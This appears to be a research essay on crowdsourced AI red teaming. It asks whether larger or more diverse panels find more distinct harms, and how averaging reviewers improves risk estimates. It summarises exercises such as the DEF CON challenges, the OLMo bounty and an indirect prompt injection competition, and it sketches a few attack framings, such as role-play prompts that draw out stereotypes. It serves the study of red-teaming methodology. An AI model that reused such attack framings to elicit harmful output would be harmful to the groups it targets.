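A platform with many hunters may still have only a small panel for testing an AI system. In YesWeHack's survey, 98% of hunters were comfortable testing web applications, but only 13% were comfortable testing AI models. If those answers are typical, about 130 of every 1,000 hunters invited to test a chatbot would be comfortable doing so.

The DEF CON bounty on OLMo drew many entrants but yielded only two reports for every five people, at an average of $37 per report. These figures depend heavily on the judges' changing prize rules, and we can't tell from them whether half as many people would have found nearly as much.

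Duplicate flaws are also harder to define in a language model, because a developer who blocks one harmful prompt may leave many variations that still work. If the developer counts each variation as a new flaw, bounty hunters will seem to keep finding new flaws indefinitely.

An AI company can avoid some of this trouble by offering a prize for one clearly defined failure. Suppose the hospital pays anyone who gets its chatbot to reveal another patient's records, and 300 hunters try and fail. The hospital can then be 95% confident that a similar hunter, making a similar effort, has less than a 1% chance of succeeding. But if 10,000 such people later attack the chatbot, as many as 100 could still succeed. The hospital has also learned nothing about wrong doses or dangerous drug combinations, because it didn't pay anyone to look for them.

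## Do more people find more in crowdsourced AI red teaming?

In several of the largest public tests of AI models, the organisers chose certain failures in advance and offered a crowd prizes for producing them. This design reveals little about other failures. AI Village, the group behind the red-teaming events at DEF CON, argues that a large crowd working together creatively can find problems better than a few experts can. Crowds have produced huge numbers of successful attacks, but none of the main exercises measured how the number of distinct risks grew as more people joined.

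### What the crowds produced

The AI company Anthropic ran one of the first big exercises, on models that are now obsolete. In it, 324 US crowdworkers, mostly from the online work platform Mechanical Turk, made 38,961 attacks (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*). The workers held short conversations with a chatbot and tried to make it behave badly on any topic they liked. They rated their own success, and by these ratings about 35% of the attacks worked.

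A small minority of about 50 people made roughly 80% of the attacks. Some workers were also much better than others at getting harmful answers. Workers on Mechanical Turk earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations, so they could earn more per hour by working quickly. Some reused a single sentence and changed only a word or two each time, and each version counted as another attack.

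Nobody counted the distinct kinds of harm in the full collection. Reviewers labelled about 1,000 of the attacks, choosing up to two of 20 topics for each. Discrimination, hate speech and violence were among the most common topics, but "Other" was common too, so the list probably left out a good deal. The reviewers also didn't agree well on which attacks had succeeded, with a kappa of 0.32 on a five-point scale and 0.49 when Ganguli and colleagues reduced the ratings to success or failure.

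Even with almost 39,000 attempts, the crowd of 324 people missed some types of attack. The models had learned partly from computer code, but Ganguli and colleagues saw no attacks that involved writing code. When Anthropic's own staff tested the models informally, they found successful types of attack that were missing from the crowd's data. One of these worked on a kind of model that the crowd had attacked nearly 8,000 times. Ganguli and colleagues don't say how long the staff spent testing, so this isn't a fair comparison between experts and a crowd.

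The DEF CON event in 2023 was far larger. According to the organisers' report, quoted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*, 2,244 people tested eight language models and produced over 17,000 conversations, or seven or eight per person, on 21 topics. AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3* explains that the organisers wanted to solve the "discovery problem", meaning that developers can't foresee every possible flaw or attack.

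The scoring didn't suit discovery very well. Michigan Public (2023) reported that the organisers had fixed the points for each kind of harm in advance. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* reports 2,702 submissions, about 1.2 per person, with success rates of 76% for faulty maths, 61% for geographic misinformation and 45% for legal misinformation. These rates show which of the chosen failures were easy to produce, but not how many failures lay outside the 21 topics.

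Public red-teaming events can be worthwhile even if participants discover little. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues drew on 26 interviews and observed three such events. They argue that the events help teach the public how AI models fail, although participants can test only systems that companies have already built.

*Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, contrasts the 2023 search for one-off prompts with the flaw reports that people wrote for the 2024 bounty on OLMo. The bounty's organisers gave participants little direction, and OLMo's documentation said that it supported all common uses of a language model, so participants could look for failures almost anywhere. Yet according to McGregor and colleagues, the vast majority of reports concerned the same claim, that the system would filter out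 harmful content.

One of the exceptions came from a participant with a background in policy research, who showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong. The developers changed the documentation to rule out that use. A security engineer won nearly a third of the prize money ($2,350 of $7,400). McGregor and colleagues describe several flaws and the changes that followed, but don't say how many distinct flaws the 200 reports contained.

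The largest recent exercise had fewer people but many more attempts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded, on 41 scenarios written by the organisers. The top 50 people accounted for about 88% of the activity. For every model tested, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts.

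| | Anthropic's crowdworkers | 2026 competition |
|---|---|---|
| People | 324 | 464 |
| Attempts | 38,961 | 271,588 |
| Share made by the top 50 | about 80% | about 88% |
| Attempts per person, top 50 | about 620 | about 4,800 |
| Attempts per person, everyone else | about 28 | about 80 |

In both exercises, the number of people was a poor measure of how much work the crowd did. If half of the less active people had not taken part, Anthropic would have lost about 10% of its attacks and the 2026 competition about 6%.

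Skill was also uneven among invited experts. IMDA (2026), a Singapore government agency, held a three-hour contest for more than 80 people from 14 institutes. Everyone attempted the same seven challenges in English and in a regional language. All of them solved at least one challenge in each language, but only six people solved all seven in both. Here too, the organisers had chosen the failures, so solving every challenge would not have revealed any new risks.

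### A straight line is not a discovery curve

In the 2026 competition, twice as many attempts led to about twice as many successes. This doesn't show that larger crowds find more distinct problems, because the competition counted every successful attack, even if it exploited a problem someone had already found. Discovery curves normally flatten as a panel grows because they count each problem only once.

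Suppose the hospital's chatbot has a single privacy flaw, and 3% of attempts to exploit it succeed. A crowd that makes 1,000 attempts will succeed about 30 times, and one that makes 100,000 attempts about 3,000 times. Successes grow in proportion to attempts, although the larger crowd has found only the same flaw. Suppose there is also a second, more dangerous flaw that one attempt in 100,000 exposes. The larger crowd has about a 63% chance of finding it, but doing so will probably add only one success to the roughly 3,000 others, so nobody could tell from the total whether the crowd had found the second flaw.

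The organisers of the 2026 competition removed only exact copies of an attack on the same model and scenario, so two attacks that differed by one word could both count. That rule left 8,648 successful attacks. Counting each scenario as one finding would give at most 41. Neither number measures new kinds of risk, because the organisers had already thought of every scenario.

The fixed list made sense for comparing how well different models resist attack. A fair comparison needs the same targets for every model, and software can score most attempts if success is defined in advance. To find unknown risks, people must be free to choose their own targets, and someone then has to work out what they have found.

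Judging reports can limit the useful size of a crowd. McGregor and colleagues compare judging each of the 200 OLMo reports to a small peer review. The judges sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because the report gave only one example of a known weakness. Some questions needed specialist knowledge, for instance about law or whether a chemical was dangerous. The judges think they managed partly because the hackers had similar experience, and they expect a broader public to send more varied reports that require more kinds of experts to assess. AI Village later acknowledged that its events had produced findings in formats that companies struggled to use on a large scale.

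Judges can also learn things that the participants don't report. While reviewing the OLMo reports, the staff discovered that they had connected the safety filter to the model more permissively than they intended. Many of the successful attacks may therefore have had the same cause, which the attackers couldn't see.

### Instructions steer the search

People in a crowd may overlook a risk because nobody suggested looking for it. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 that relied on people and 190 that were automated. The instructions ranged from one line to several hundred words. Some only asked for bad behaviour, while others named one kind of harm and defined it in detail. The time allowed ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks.

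To find out how much the wording of instructions matters, Feffer and colleagues ran a simulation with AI models in place of human attackers. They took five sets of instructions that organisations had written for people, including Anthropic's from 2022. A model then rewrote each set in nine ways, one for each combination of three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and loss of autonomy) and three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. An AI attacker produced 100 attacks from each version for each of five target models, for a total of 22,500, of which 20,812 gave usable results.

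| Instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With a definition of the harm | 15.1% |
| Without a definition | 18.7% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |

At these rates, a crowd without examples would have to make about 50% more attempts to get as many successes as a crowd with examples. An organiser who wants more successes might do better to rewrite the instructions than to recruit 50% more people. The comparison is rough because no set had versions both with and without examples, and other differences between the sets may explain part of the gap.

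More specific instructions raised the success rate for some harms and lowered it for others. For psychological harm, the rate rose from 20.7% when the instructions named only the general area to 22.7% when they named a particular harm within it. For physical harm, it fell from 14.6% to 12.5%, perhaps because a request for something obviously dangerous is more likely to trigger a refusal. Feffer and colleagues found the same main patterns when they repeated the simulation with a leading commercial model as the attacker, and again with it as the target.

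Feffer and colleagues conclude that the design of an exercise largely determines the range of risks it covers. Their simulation supports this only indirectly, because it measured how often attacks on a named harm succeeded, not how many kinds of harm the attackers found. Examples might even raise the success rate while narrowing the search, if attackers copy them. AI attackers may also respond to instructions differently from people, who can get bored, ignore what they read or ask the organisers for help.

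The crowd exercises offer some direct support for the conclusion. Anthropic's instructions didn't mention code, and Ganguli and colleagues saw no attacks involving it. They say they could have mentioned code but kept the instructions loose to encourage creativity. Loose instructions didn't produce much variety at DEF CON in 2024 either, since most people targeted the content filter. An organiser who wants broad coverage could assign some people to particular areas and let others choose their own.

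### Paying for novelty

Another way to get people to search in different places is to pay them for finding something different. *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2025) reports two experiments that tried this. Both were preregistered, meaning the researchers published their hypotheses and planned analysis beforehand. They recruited 521 people for the first and 554 for the second through Prolific, a website that finds participants for research. Each person had three chats with a small language model from 2023 and tried to make it write harassing messages.

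Software scored every reply for harassment and novelty. The novelty score measured how much a reply's meaning differed from that of the most similar earlier message. One group saw only the harassment score and earned a bonus in proportion to it. The other saw both scores and earned a bonus based on their product.

Suppose a reply scores 0.8 for harassment and is halfway up the novelty scale. Someone paid only for harassment would earn 0.8 times the basic bonus. In the first experiment, novelty ran from 0 to 1, so someone paid for both harassment and novelty would earn 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 times the bonus. Lower pay might have discouraged that group, so in the second experiment Rehse and colleagues ran the scale from 1 to 2. The same reply would then earn 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 times the bonus.

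In both experiments, people paid for novelty as well as harassment scored lower than those paid only for harassment on the researchers' main measure, which multiplied harassment by novelty for the best reply in each chat. They were less successful at getting harassing replies, and their best replies weren't significantly more novel. The two groups sent similar numbers of messages, so the people paid for novelty didn't simply give up. Rehse and colleagues think that pursuing two goals at once was too hard for many participants.

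People's prompts became slightly more varied, but the chatbot's replies showed no consistent increase in variety. Measuring a crowd's variety by its prompts is therefore a problem, because many different prompts can produce much the same harmful answer.

The people paid for novelty also tended to move towards the same new subjects. Rehse and colleagues suggest that participants may have had similar ideas about what would count as novel. If so, telling 500 people to be original could lead many of them to the same subjects. Participants could see from the novelty score how unusual their last reply was, but not which areas nobody had tried. Bug bounties have a similar weakness, because hunters often don't know what others have already reported.

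When Rehse and colleagues looked only at replies above a minimum level of harassment, those from people paid for novelty were more novel in both experiments, whichever minimum the researchers chose. Paying for novelty might therefore work better if only attacks harmful enough to matter qualified. But this comparison leaves out the extra failed attempts, which are one of the scheme's drawbacks.

The study is a draft and lacks several of the tables needed to check its results. It also mentions "over 200 participants" without explaining how that number relates to the 521 and 554 recruits. Even if the results are correct, the experiments covered only one type of harm, so they can't show whether payments would help a crowd discover new types. The software could also give high novelty scores to an insult about politics and another about sport, even if one fix would prevent both.

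### Headcount or effort?

These exercises differed in the number of people, their effort and skill, and the design of the task, so comparing the totals can't show which of these mattered most. The 2023 DEF CON event had almost five times as many people as the 2026 competition, but it produced only about a third as many submissions as the competition had successful attacks. The competition lasted longer and had different targets and rules, so this gap doesn't show that smaller crowds are more productive.

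Some comparisons within the exercises are more useful. In the 2026 competition, successes rose with attempts, so effort clearly affected how many successes people had. The top 50 people by successes had about 88% of the successes, and the top 50 by attempts made about 88% of the attempts. If these were the same people, they succeeded about as often per attempt as everyone else and did well mainly because they tried more. But the two groups may have been different. Anthropic's data contain clearer evidence of skill, because Ganguli and colleagues estimated how effective each worker was and found large differences.

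Participants' performance also depends on how the task is designed. The security engineer who won the most money on OLMo began with single-prompt jailbreaks, which the judges eventually stopped paying for. After several talks with the judges, the engineer produced broader evidence and won two $500 prizes and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. McGregor and colleagues believe that the engineer wouldn't have persisted without the early $50 prizes and the later, stricter rules. Under a different scoring system, the same person could have looked like one of the weaker participants.

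The effect of headcount alone is the hardest to measure, because none of the exercises varied the number of people while keeping the total effort fixed. Suppose the hospital can collect 1,000 attempts on its chatbot, either from ten people making 100 each or from 100 people making ten each. If every attempt had the same chance of exposing a given flaw, whoever made it, the two panels would do equally well.

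The panel of 100 would do better if people soon ran out of ideas, as bug bounty hunters seem to within a single program. It would also do better if its members thought of different things to try, which may depend on their backgrounds. The panel of ten could do better if people needed practice, as the security engineer did. These effects could all occur at once, and the best balance may differ between easy and hard targets.

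Recruiting more people also raises the chance of finding the few who will make most of the attacks. The 50 most active people made up about 15% of Anthropic's crowd and 11% of the 2026 competition. If new recruits were similar, every extra 100 would bring perhaps 11 to 15 very active attackers. An organiser who could identify them beforehand would need a much smaller crowd. However, the less active people may have tried things that the most active never thought of, and neither study checked this.

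Anthropic's data could help answer this, because Anthropic recorded which attacks came from the same worker. Researchers would first have to label far more than 3% of the attacks and let reviewers add new types of harm when the 20 topics didn't fit. They could then draw 1,000 attacks from ten workers and another 1,000 from 100 workers, repeat this many times, and compare how many types of harm each set contained. If the attacks from 100 workers regularly covered more types, the extra people would have found types of harm that more attacks from the same few people did not.

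## Do people of different backgrounds find different AI harms?

Many organisers recruit from different countries and social groups, hoping to find people who will try or see things that others don't. In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) argue that the members of AI companies' own teams are often too alike to cover the full range of harms, and that public exercises can draw on the diversity of a whole nation.

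People of different backgrounds might *rate* the same output differently, *notice* different harms in it, or *elicit* different harms from the system. An example in IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) involves all three. The report covers the 2024 Singapore contest, which tested four language models for cultural bias. One participant asked a model to write a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners, convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use, and to give each a suitable name. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name.

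A reviewer had to think of that request, notice that the names followed local stereotypes, and decide that this was bad enough to report. A foreign reviewer might have read the same conversation and seen nothing wrong.

There is good evidence that people's backgrounds affect how they rate AI outputs, although the effects are mostly small. The evidence that background affects which harms people notice is weaker, and hardly anyone has tested whether people of different backgrounds elicit different harms.

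### Rating the same output

In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) had 227 people attack a Google chatbot and 308 people judge the resulting 8,360 conversations. Some attackers had to try to get the chatbot to produce hate speech or stereotypes about a group defined by race, gender or both. The researchers compared judges who belonged to the targeted group with judges who did not.

| Conversations judged to break the rule | Members of the targeted group | Other judges |
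|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% |
| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% |
| Both together | 45% | 39% |

The difference for stereotypes could easily be due to chance. (The paper's main text gives 30% for the other judges overall, but its tables give 38% or 39%.)

Suppose two people judge each hate speech conversation and one objection is enough to report it. If their judgments are independent, two outsiders would report 65% of the conversations, an outsider and a group member 71%, and two group members 75%. A mixed pair would report more conversations than two group members only if outsiders tended to object to conversations that members let pass.

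Differences of this size also appear in other data. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched more than 1,000 records and found only eight sets of safety ratings that recorded both the raters' demographics and where they came from. The rated items included chatbot conversations, generated images and hateful posts. Some raters are generally stricter than others, and the researchers estimated how much of this variation the raters' backgrounds explain. Age, gender and (where recorded) ethnicity explained about 5% on average, as did cultural zone, a grouping of countries whose people give similar answers in a worldwide survey of values.

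Together, age, gender, ethnicity and country explain only about 10% of the variation in how strict raters are, so an organiser who knows them can still predict this only poorly for any one rater.

Small differences between groups can still change a verdict. If 45% of one group and 55% of another consider an answer unsafe, their majority votes give opposite results. Saakyan and colleagues divided countries into four broad cultural groups and looked for items that a majority of exactly one group would probably consider unsafe. In most of the datasets, roughly 10% of items qualified. One was an angry comment about the Catholic Church. None of the eight raters from more secular countries objected to it, but all five from more traditional countries did.

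Chance probably accounts for some of that 10%. If two groups of five raters had identical views, and each rater had a 20% chance of calling an item unsafe, the item would still count as culturally sensitive about 9% of the time, by my calculation from the paper's rule. If each rater's chance were 40%, it would count about 27% of the time. With larger groups, this would happen less often for clear-cut items, but not for items on which people are evenly split. When Saakyan and colleagues applied a stricter threshold, that 10% fell to about 3%.

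Raters often split almost evenly. For *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023), Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues collected 40 ratings for each of 990 chatbot conversations from a pool of 96 people in India and the United States. On about a quarter of the conversations, between 15 and 25 people chose each side. Most projects use only three to five raters, who could easily all agree on such a conversation by chance.

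The same study gives two reasons not to treat one person's answers as representative of a group. Indian men disagreed with one another almost three times as much as American raters did, so one Indian man's answers would be a poor guide to the others'. Individual raters were also inconsistent. Of 19 who took part again four months later, 11 changed at least ten of their answers, and one changed 3,199.

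### Noticing what others accept

Rating studies usually show people an output and ask whether it breaks a particular rule. A reviewer reading hundreds of ordinary answers isn't told which problem to look for, so differences in knowledge between reviewers may matter more.

The judges' written explanations in STAR suggest that the two groups objected to different things. Members of the targeted group more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes, which present a generalisation about a group as praise. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when a user said something offensive and the chatbot did not challenge it. If that pattern is real, a mixed pair could catch some conversations that two group members would both accept. But Weidinger and colleagues inferred it from a sample of explanations and did not count how often each kind of objection occurred.

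A much larger gap appeared in *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024), a public contest to find innocent-looking prompts that make image generators produce harmful images. Eighty-eight people submitted about 1,500 images and labelled the harm in each. Five professional raters from a pool of 14 then labelled each image again.

| Harm | Images labelled by the submitter | By at least one rater | By at least three raters |
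|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual imagery | 821 | 828 | 769 |
| Violence | 322 | 386 | 214 |
| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 150 | 3 |
| Hate symbols, hate groups and harassment | 36 | 119 | 4 |

The raters largely agreed with the submitters about nudity, but hardly ever about stereotypes. A majority vote would have removed at least 404 of the 407 images that submitters considered stereotyped. Quaye and colleagues suspect that people's backgrounds and experiences explain the gap, and think the raters were probably less diverse than the submitters.

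That may be right, but the contest didn't record individual participants' backgrounds, so nobody can check. The raters had professional training in safety labelling and may have applied a narrower definition of a stereotype. One participant also supplied about 37% of all submissions, so the gap could partly reflect that person's idea of what counts as bias.

The Singapore contest has clearer cases in which a reviewer needed particular knowledge. A Thai team told a model that a Thai idiom was an insult to stubborn older women, and the model agreed and elaborated. According to IMDA, people often use the idiom for someone clever or experienced. A reviewer who didn't know the idiom would have had no reason to object to the model's answer.

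Local knowledge doesn't guarantee that a participant's finding is sound, though. A Vietnamese participant asked why a company might think women are unsuited to management. The model replied that some people may be prejudiced because women often look after children. The report lists this as a successful attack, on the grounds that the model assumed women were unsuitable and justified that assumption. But a reader could reasonably say the model was describing a prejudice, as the user had asked. A varied panel therefore also needs people who can check findings.

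### Eliciting different harms

STAR also tested whether people are better at attacking a chatbot when the attack concerns their own group. The researchers assigned half of the attacks on each demographic group to its members and half to outsiders. On one measure, members succeeded 41% of the time and outsiders 35%. On another, the rates were 26% and 29%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

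This is the most direct comparison available, and it provides little evidence that people are better at attacks on their own group. However, it measured how often attacks succeeded, not which harms they exposed. Two groups could both succeed 35% of the time while finding entirely different stereotypes. The attackers also had detailed instructions that named the group and the rule to break, which may have supplied some of the knowledge that group members would otherwise have contributed.

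In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied what people draw on when they test chatbots for a stereotype about themselves. Their 20 participants had attended universities outside Seoul, which many South Koreans regard as inferior. Each spent up to 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini express this prejudice. Together they made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful.

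Participants built their prompts from discrimination they had experienced, witnessed or feared. One had worked as a private tutor and had heard that parents in a certain area wanted only graduates of prestigious universities. They asked the chatbot to play a parent interviewing a tutor and then gossiping about the tutor to a friend. Others wrote prompts about job interviews, blind dates and meals with snobbish relatives. Participants also said they used their own discomfort to judge when an answer was worth a follow-up question.

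Participants objected to some answers that contained no insult. For example, some chatbots treated discrimination against regional graduates as a fact of life and advised the user to overcome it through personal effort. They considered this harmful because it presented an injustice as something the victim should fix.

The study shows convincingly that people can turn such experiences into attacks, but not that other people would have missed the same harms, because nobody else tried. Participants believed that outsiders would lack the material for these attacks, but graduates of Seoul's universities know the stereotype too. Some may know better how people talk about regional graduates when none are in the room. All 20 participants also had a sheet of suggested attack strategies, which many adapted by adding details from their own lives.

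Another problem is that participants judged their own success. Those who were more sensitive to bias recorded more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.49). They may have been better at eliciting biased answers, or they may have been more likely than others to count an answer as biased. Someone else would have to judge the same conversations to determine which. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control group and call for a direct comparison of insiders and outsiders.

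This work can also hurt the people who do it. Afterwards, participants were more distressed and believed others saw their group less favourably, and five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. If outsiders could find the same harms, an organiser would have a strong reason not to ask the people affected to do this work.

### Nine countries, one contest

The 2024 Singapore contest offers the widest comparison between countries. Its in-person round included 54 experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies. They tested the models in English and in a regional language, writing as ordinary users would instead of trying to trick the models.

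Before the contest, each national team voted for the three kinds of bias that most concerned it. Malaysia and Singapore chose the same three (ethnicity, religion and social class), while seven of the 36 pairs of countries had none in common. The average overlap was 26%, compared with about 23% if every team had picked three of nine categories at random.

The teams' priorities therefore differed about as much as they would have by chance. But the teams were voting on what mattered in their own countries, before anyone had tested a model. The votes suggest that teams would test different areas if they could choose. The organisers then gave every team the same four areas to test, plus a fifth for biases specific to one country, so it is hard to tell which areas the teams would have chosen.

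Several teams mentioned a prejudice that rural people are backward. Examples include prejudice against people from Okinawa in Japan and from eastern Malaysia. The matching rule again determines whether these count as one finding or several.

In the contest, human annotators accepted 67% of the responses that participants reported in regional languages, compared with 49% of those in English. IMDA takes this as a sign that the models' safeguards are weaker outside English, but warns that other factors may have contributed.

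Each country had its own annotator for the regional language, but staff affiliated with IMDA scored all the English reports. An annotator from Vietnam may recognise a Vietnamese stereotype that someone in Singapore would reject as harmless. Part of the 18-point gap could therefore reflect how reports were rated rather than what participants elicited. The percentages also exclude answers that participants chose not to report.

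The 2026 contest, which tested whether AI applications leak confidential data, provides better evidence that different languages expose different weaknesses. The Vietnamese team quickly found a weakness in the Vietnamese version, but according to IMDA, the same approach didn't work as well on versions in other languages. A panel that tested in only one language could have missed this weakness, however many ethnic groups its members came from.

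### Background, skill or method?

The case for demographic variety is strongest when recognising a harm takes knowledge that few outsiders have, such as how to read Thai or identify a Malay name. Organisers often can't list such knowledge in advance because they lack it themselves, so recruiting people from many backgrounds is a sensible way to get some of it.

The opposing case is that labels such as age, gender and ethnicity are poor guides to what a particular person knows. These labels explain little of the variation in ratings, and matching attackers to the targeted group made no clear difference in STAR. An organiser who needs someone who can read Thai can ask for that skill directly. Kim and colleagues, for example, asked applicants to describe unpleasant experiences of the stereotype instead of accepting anyone who had attended a regional university.

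Professional expertise has a more obvious link to what people find, as in the telephone banking study. A pharmacist, for example, knows which doses are dangerous regardless of where they grew up. Kim and colleagues cite research in which medical professionals found serious clinical risks in healthcare AI that technical teams had overlooked.

In the Singapore contest, annotators accepted about the same share of reports from invited experts (60%) as from a larger group of online participants (61%). The 54 experts produced 1,335 accepted reports in half a day, about 25 each. In a later online round, 308 people from seven countries produced 1,887, about six each. The comparison is rough because the rounds differed in length and countries, and the totals don't show how many distinct biases either group found.

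Changing how people use a system may matter even more. Weidinger and colleagues compared three red-teaming exercises (their own, Anthropic's and the 2023 DEF CON event) with conversations that ordinary users had flagged for undesirable behaviour. They sorted the conversations into 20 clusters by subject. Three clusters (everyday advice, images and software, and failures to respond) contained 49% of the users' conversations but less than 1% of the red teamers'.

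Some of those complaints were probably about unhelpful answers rather than harms, and the chatbots and their features differed. Even so, all three exercises largely missed the situations in which ordinary users had trouble. A much more diverse red team could still have missed those situations if its members had only tried to extract passwords or hate speech.

Organisers can also waste the variety they recruit. In a 2024 pilot with the US standards agency NIST, described by Kennedy and colleagues, any adult living in the United States could enrol, and 457 people did. They all had the same three tasks: to get harmful food advice from a meal planner, errors from a travel adviser and spoilers from a film guide. The organisers then drew the testers for a second exercise from the 30 highest scorers. Kennedy and colleagues say this still produced a team with a broad range of backgrounds, but it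 could exclude a lower-scoring tester who would find problems that all the top scorers miss.

On the present evidence, the hospital should recruit first for language, relevant experience and ways of using the chatbot. It should then add people from any group the chatbot might treat badly, particularly to read its answers.

### A fair test

To isolate the effect of background, an experiment would have to compare panels of equal size and effort that differ only in their mix of backgrounds. The hospital could recruit 40 patients who grew up in Vietnam and 40 who grew up in the United States, all fluent in English and similar in age, education and experience with chatbots. Each patient would work alone for two hours, testing the same version of the chatbot with the same instructions and pay.

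Because everyone works alone, researchers could assemble the panels afterwards. They would draw thousands of panels of ten, some from one group and others with five people from each, and count the distinct findings in each panel. The people who decide which reports match would follow a written rule and wouldn't know who had filed them. To check whether any benefit came from background, the researchers could shuffle the labels "Vietnam" and "United States" among the 80 people and repeat the analysis. If background explains the benefit, the real mixed panels should gain more than the shuffled ones.

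A second step would test separately whether people from the two countries notice different harms and whether their prompts elicit different harms. New readers from both countries would read all the conversations without knowing who wrote the prompts. If the readers from Vietnam found harms that the American readers missed in the same conversations, the hospital would need varied readers, but anyone could write the prompts. If the two groups' conversations contained different harms regardless of who read them, it would need varied prompt writers too. Finally, the readers would rate the severity of an agreed list of harms, so that disagreements about severity wouldn't be mistaken for differences in what people had found.

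The same design could compare background with other kinds of variety. The hospital could randomly assign bilingual patients to work in English or Vietnamese, which would separate the effect of language from that of upbringing. Other panels could replace five patients with five pharmacists, or ask half of their members to use the chatbot as they would at home while the rest tried to make it fail. If every panel had the same number of people and hours, the hospital could see which change helped reviewers find the largest number of distinct harms.

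## Do larger panels also give better estimates of how likely a risk is?

Once the hospital has a list of problems, it needs to know how likely each one is so it can decide which to fix first. Averaging the reviewers' estimates suits this job. If one reviewer expects 50 wrong doses in every 10,000 conversations and another expects 10, their errors may partly cancel out, and a larger panel gives errors more chances to cancel. But averaging can't remove the errors that reviewers share.

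### How many reviewers is a panel worth?

Suppose every reviewer's error has the same variance, σ², and any two reviewers' errors have a correlation of r. If r is 0, one reviewer's error is no guide to another's, and if r is 1, they all make the same error. The error of the average is the sum of the n individual errors divided by n. Its variance is therefore the sum of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ², all divided by n², which comes to

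σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

With k fully independent reviewers, the variance would be σ²/k. The two are equal when

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

This k is the *effective number of reviewers*, the number of independent reviewers who would provide as much information as the actual panel. Dividing the top and bottom by n gives k = 1 / (r + (1 − r)/n). If r is between 0 and 1, the denominator is larger than r, so k cannot exceed 1/r.

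| Reviewers | Effective number if r = 0.1 | If r = 0.3 | If r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones, and derived upper bounds on that number. The formula above covers the simplest case, where all reviewers are equally accurate and equally correlated. The result was unexpected enough that a later note in the same journal, *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991), was written to explain it intuitively.

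A panel reaches 90% of its limit with 81 reviewers if r is 0.1, with 21 if r is 0.3 and with nine if r is 0.5. Suppose each of the hospital's reviewers is typically off by 20 wrong doses per 10,000 conversations. If r is 0.3, the average of ten reviewers is typically off by 12 and the average of 100 by 11. If their errors were independent, those figures would be 6 and 2.

Independence can even make up for a lack of skill, as Hogarth showed in work discussed in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012). For example, the hospital could ask specialists, who are typically off by 20 and whose errors have a correlation of r = 0.5, or outsiders, who are typically off by 30 and whose errors have a correlation of r = 0.1. Three specialists give a more accurate average than three outsiders, but with six or more people in each group, the outsiders' average is more accurate.

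In practice, r is hard to measure because it describes how correlated reviewers' errors are, and nobody can calculate an error without knowing the right answer. Close agreement between reviewers could mean they share a mistake or are all correct. The hospital can check last month's estimates against the chatbot's records, but nobody can do that for a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

### Where the gains flatten

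Many people underestimate how much averaging reduces error. Mannes and colleagues described a committee of five people whose forecasts of attendance at a film series were typically off by 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people. They asked 96 adults how far off the average of the five forecasts would typically be, and 67 answered 30. That is right only if all five members always err in the same direction. If their errors on one film were +10, −20, +30, −40 and +50, the average would be off by just 6, less than the best member's error of 10.

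Relying on the forecaster with the best record instead of a panel can mislead. Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate of roughly 50 economists on a *Wall Street Journal* panel in the second half of 2005. For the next six months, Sohn ranked 34th on growth and 32nd on inflation.

As a compromise, Mannes and colleagues proposed ranking people by past accuracy and averaging only the top few. They tested this on 40 sets of laboratory estimates, from nearly 1,400 people, and on about 28,000 forecasts that professional economists made between 1969 and 2009. The average of the top three to six people consistently beat the single best forecaster and did at least as well as the average of the whole panel. Mannes and colleagues also cite Libby and Blashfield's earlier suggestion that most of the benefit of averaging comes from the first three people.

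Selection works only if the organiser has some way to tell who forecasts well. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, describe forecasting skill as a stable trait, which suggests that a track record on similar questions is a reasonable guide. The hospital could keep such records for wrong doses, which it can count every month, but it has no comparable record for a disaster that might happen once.

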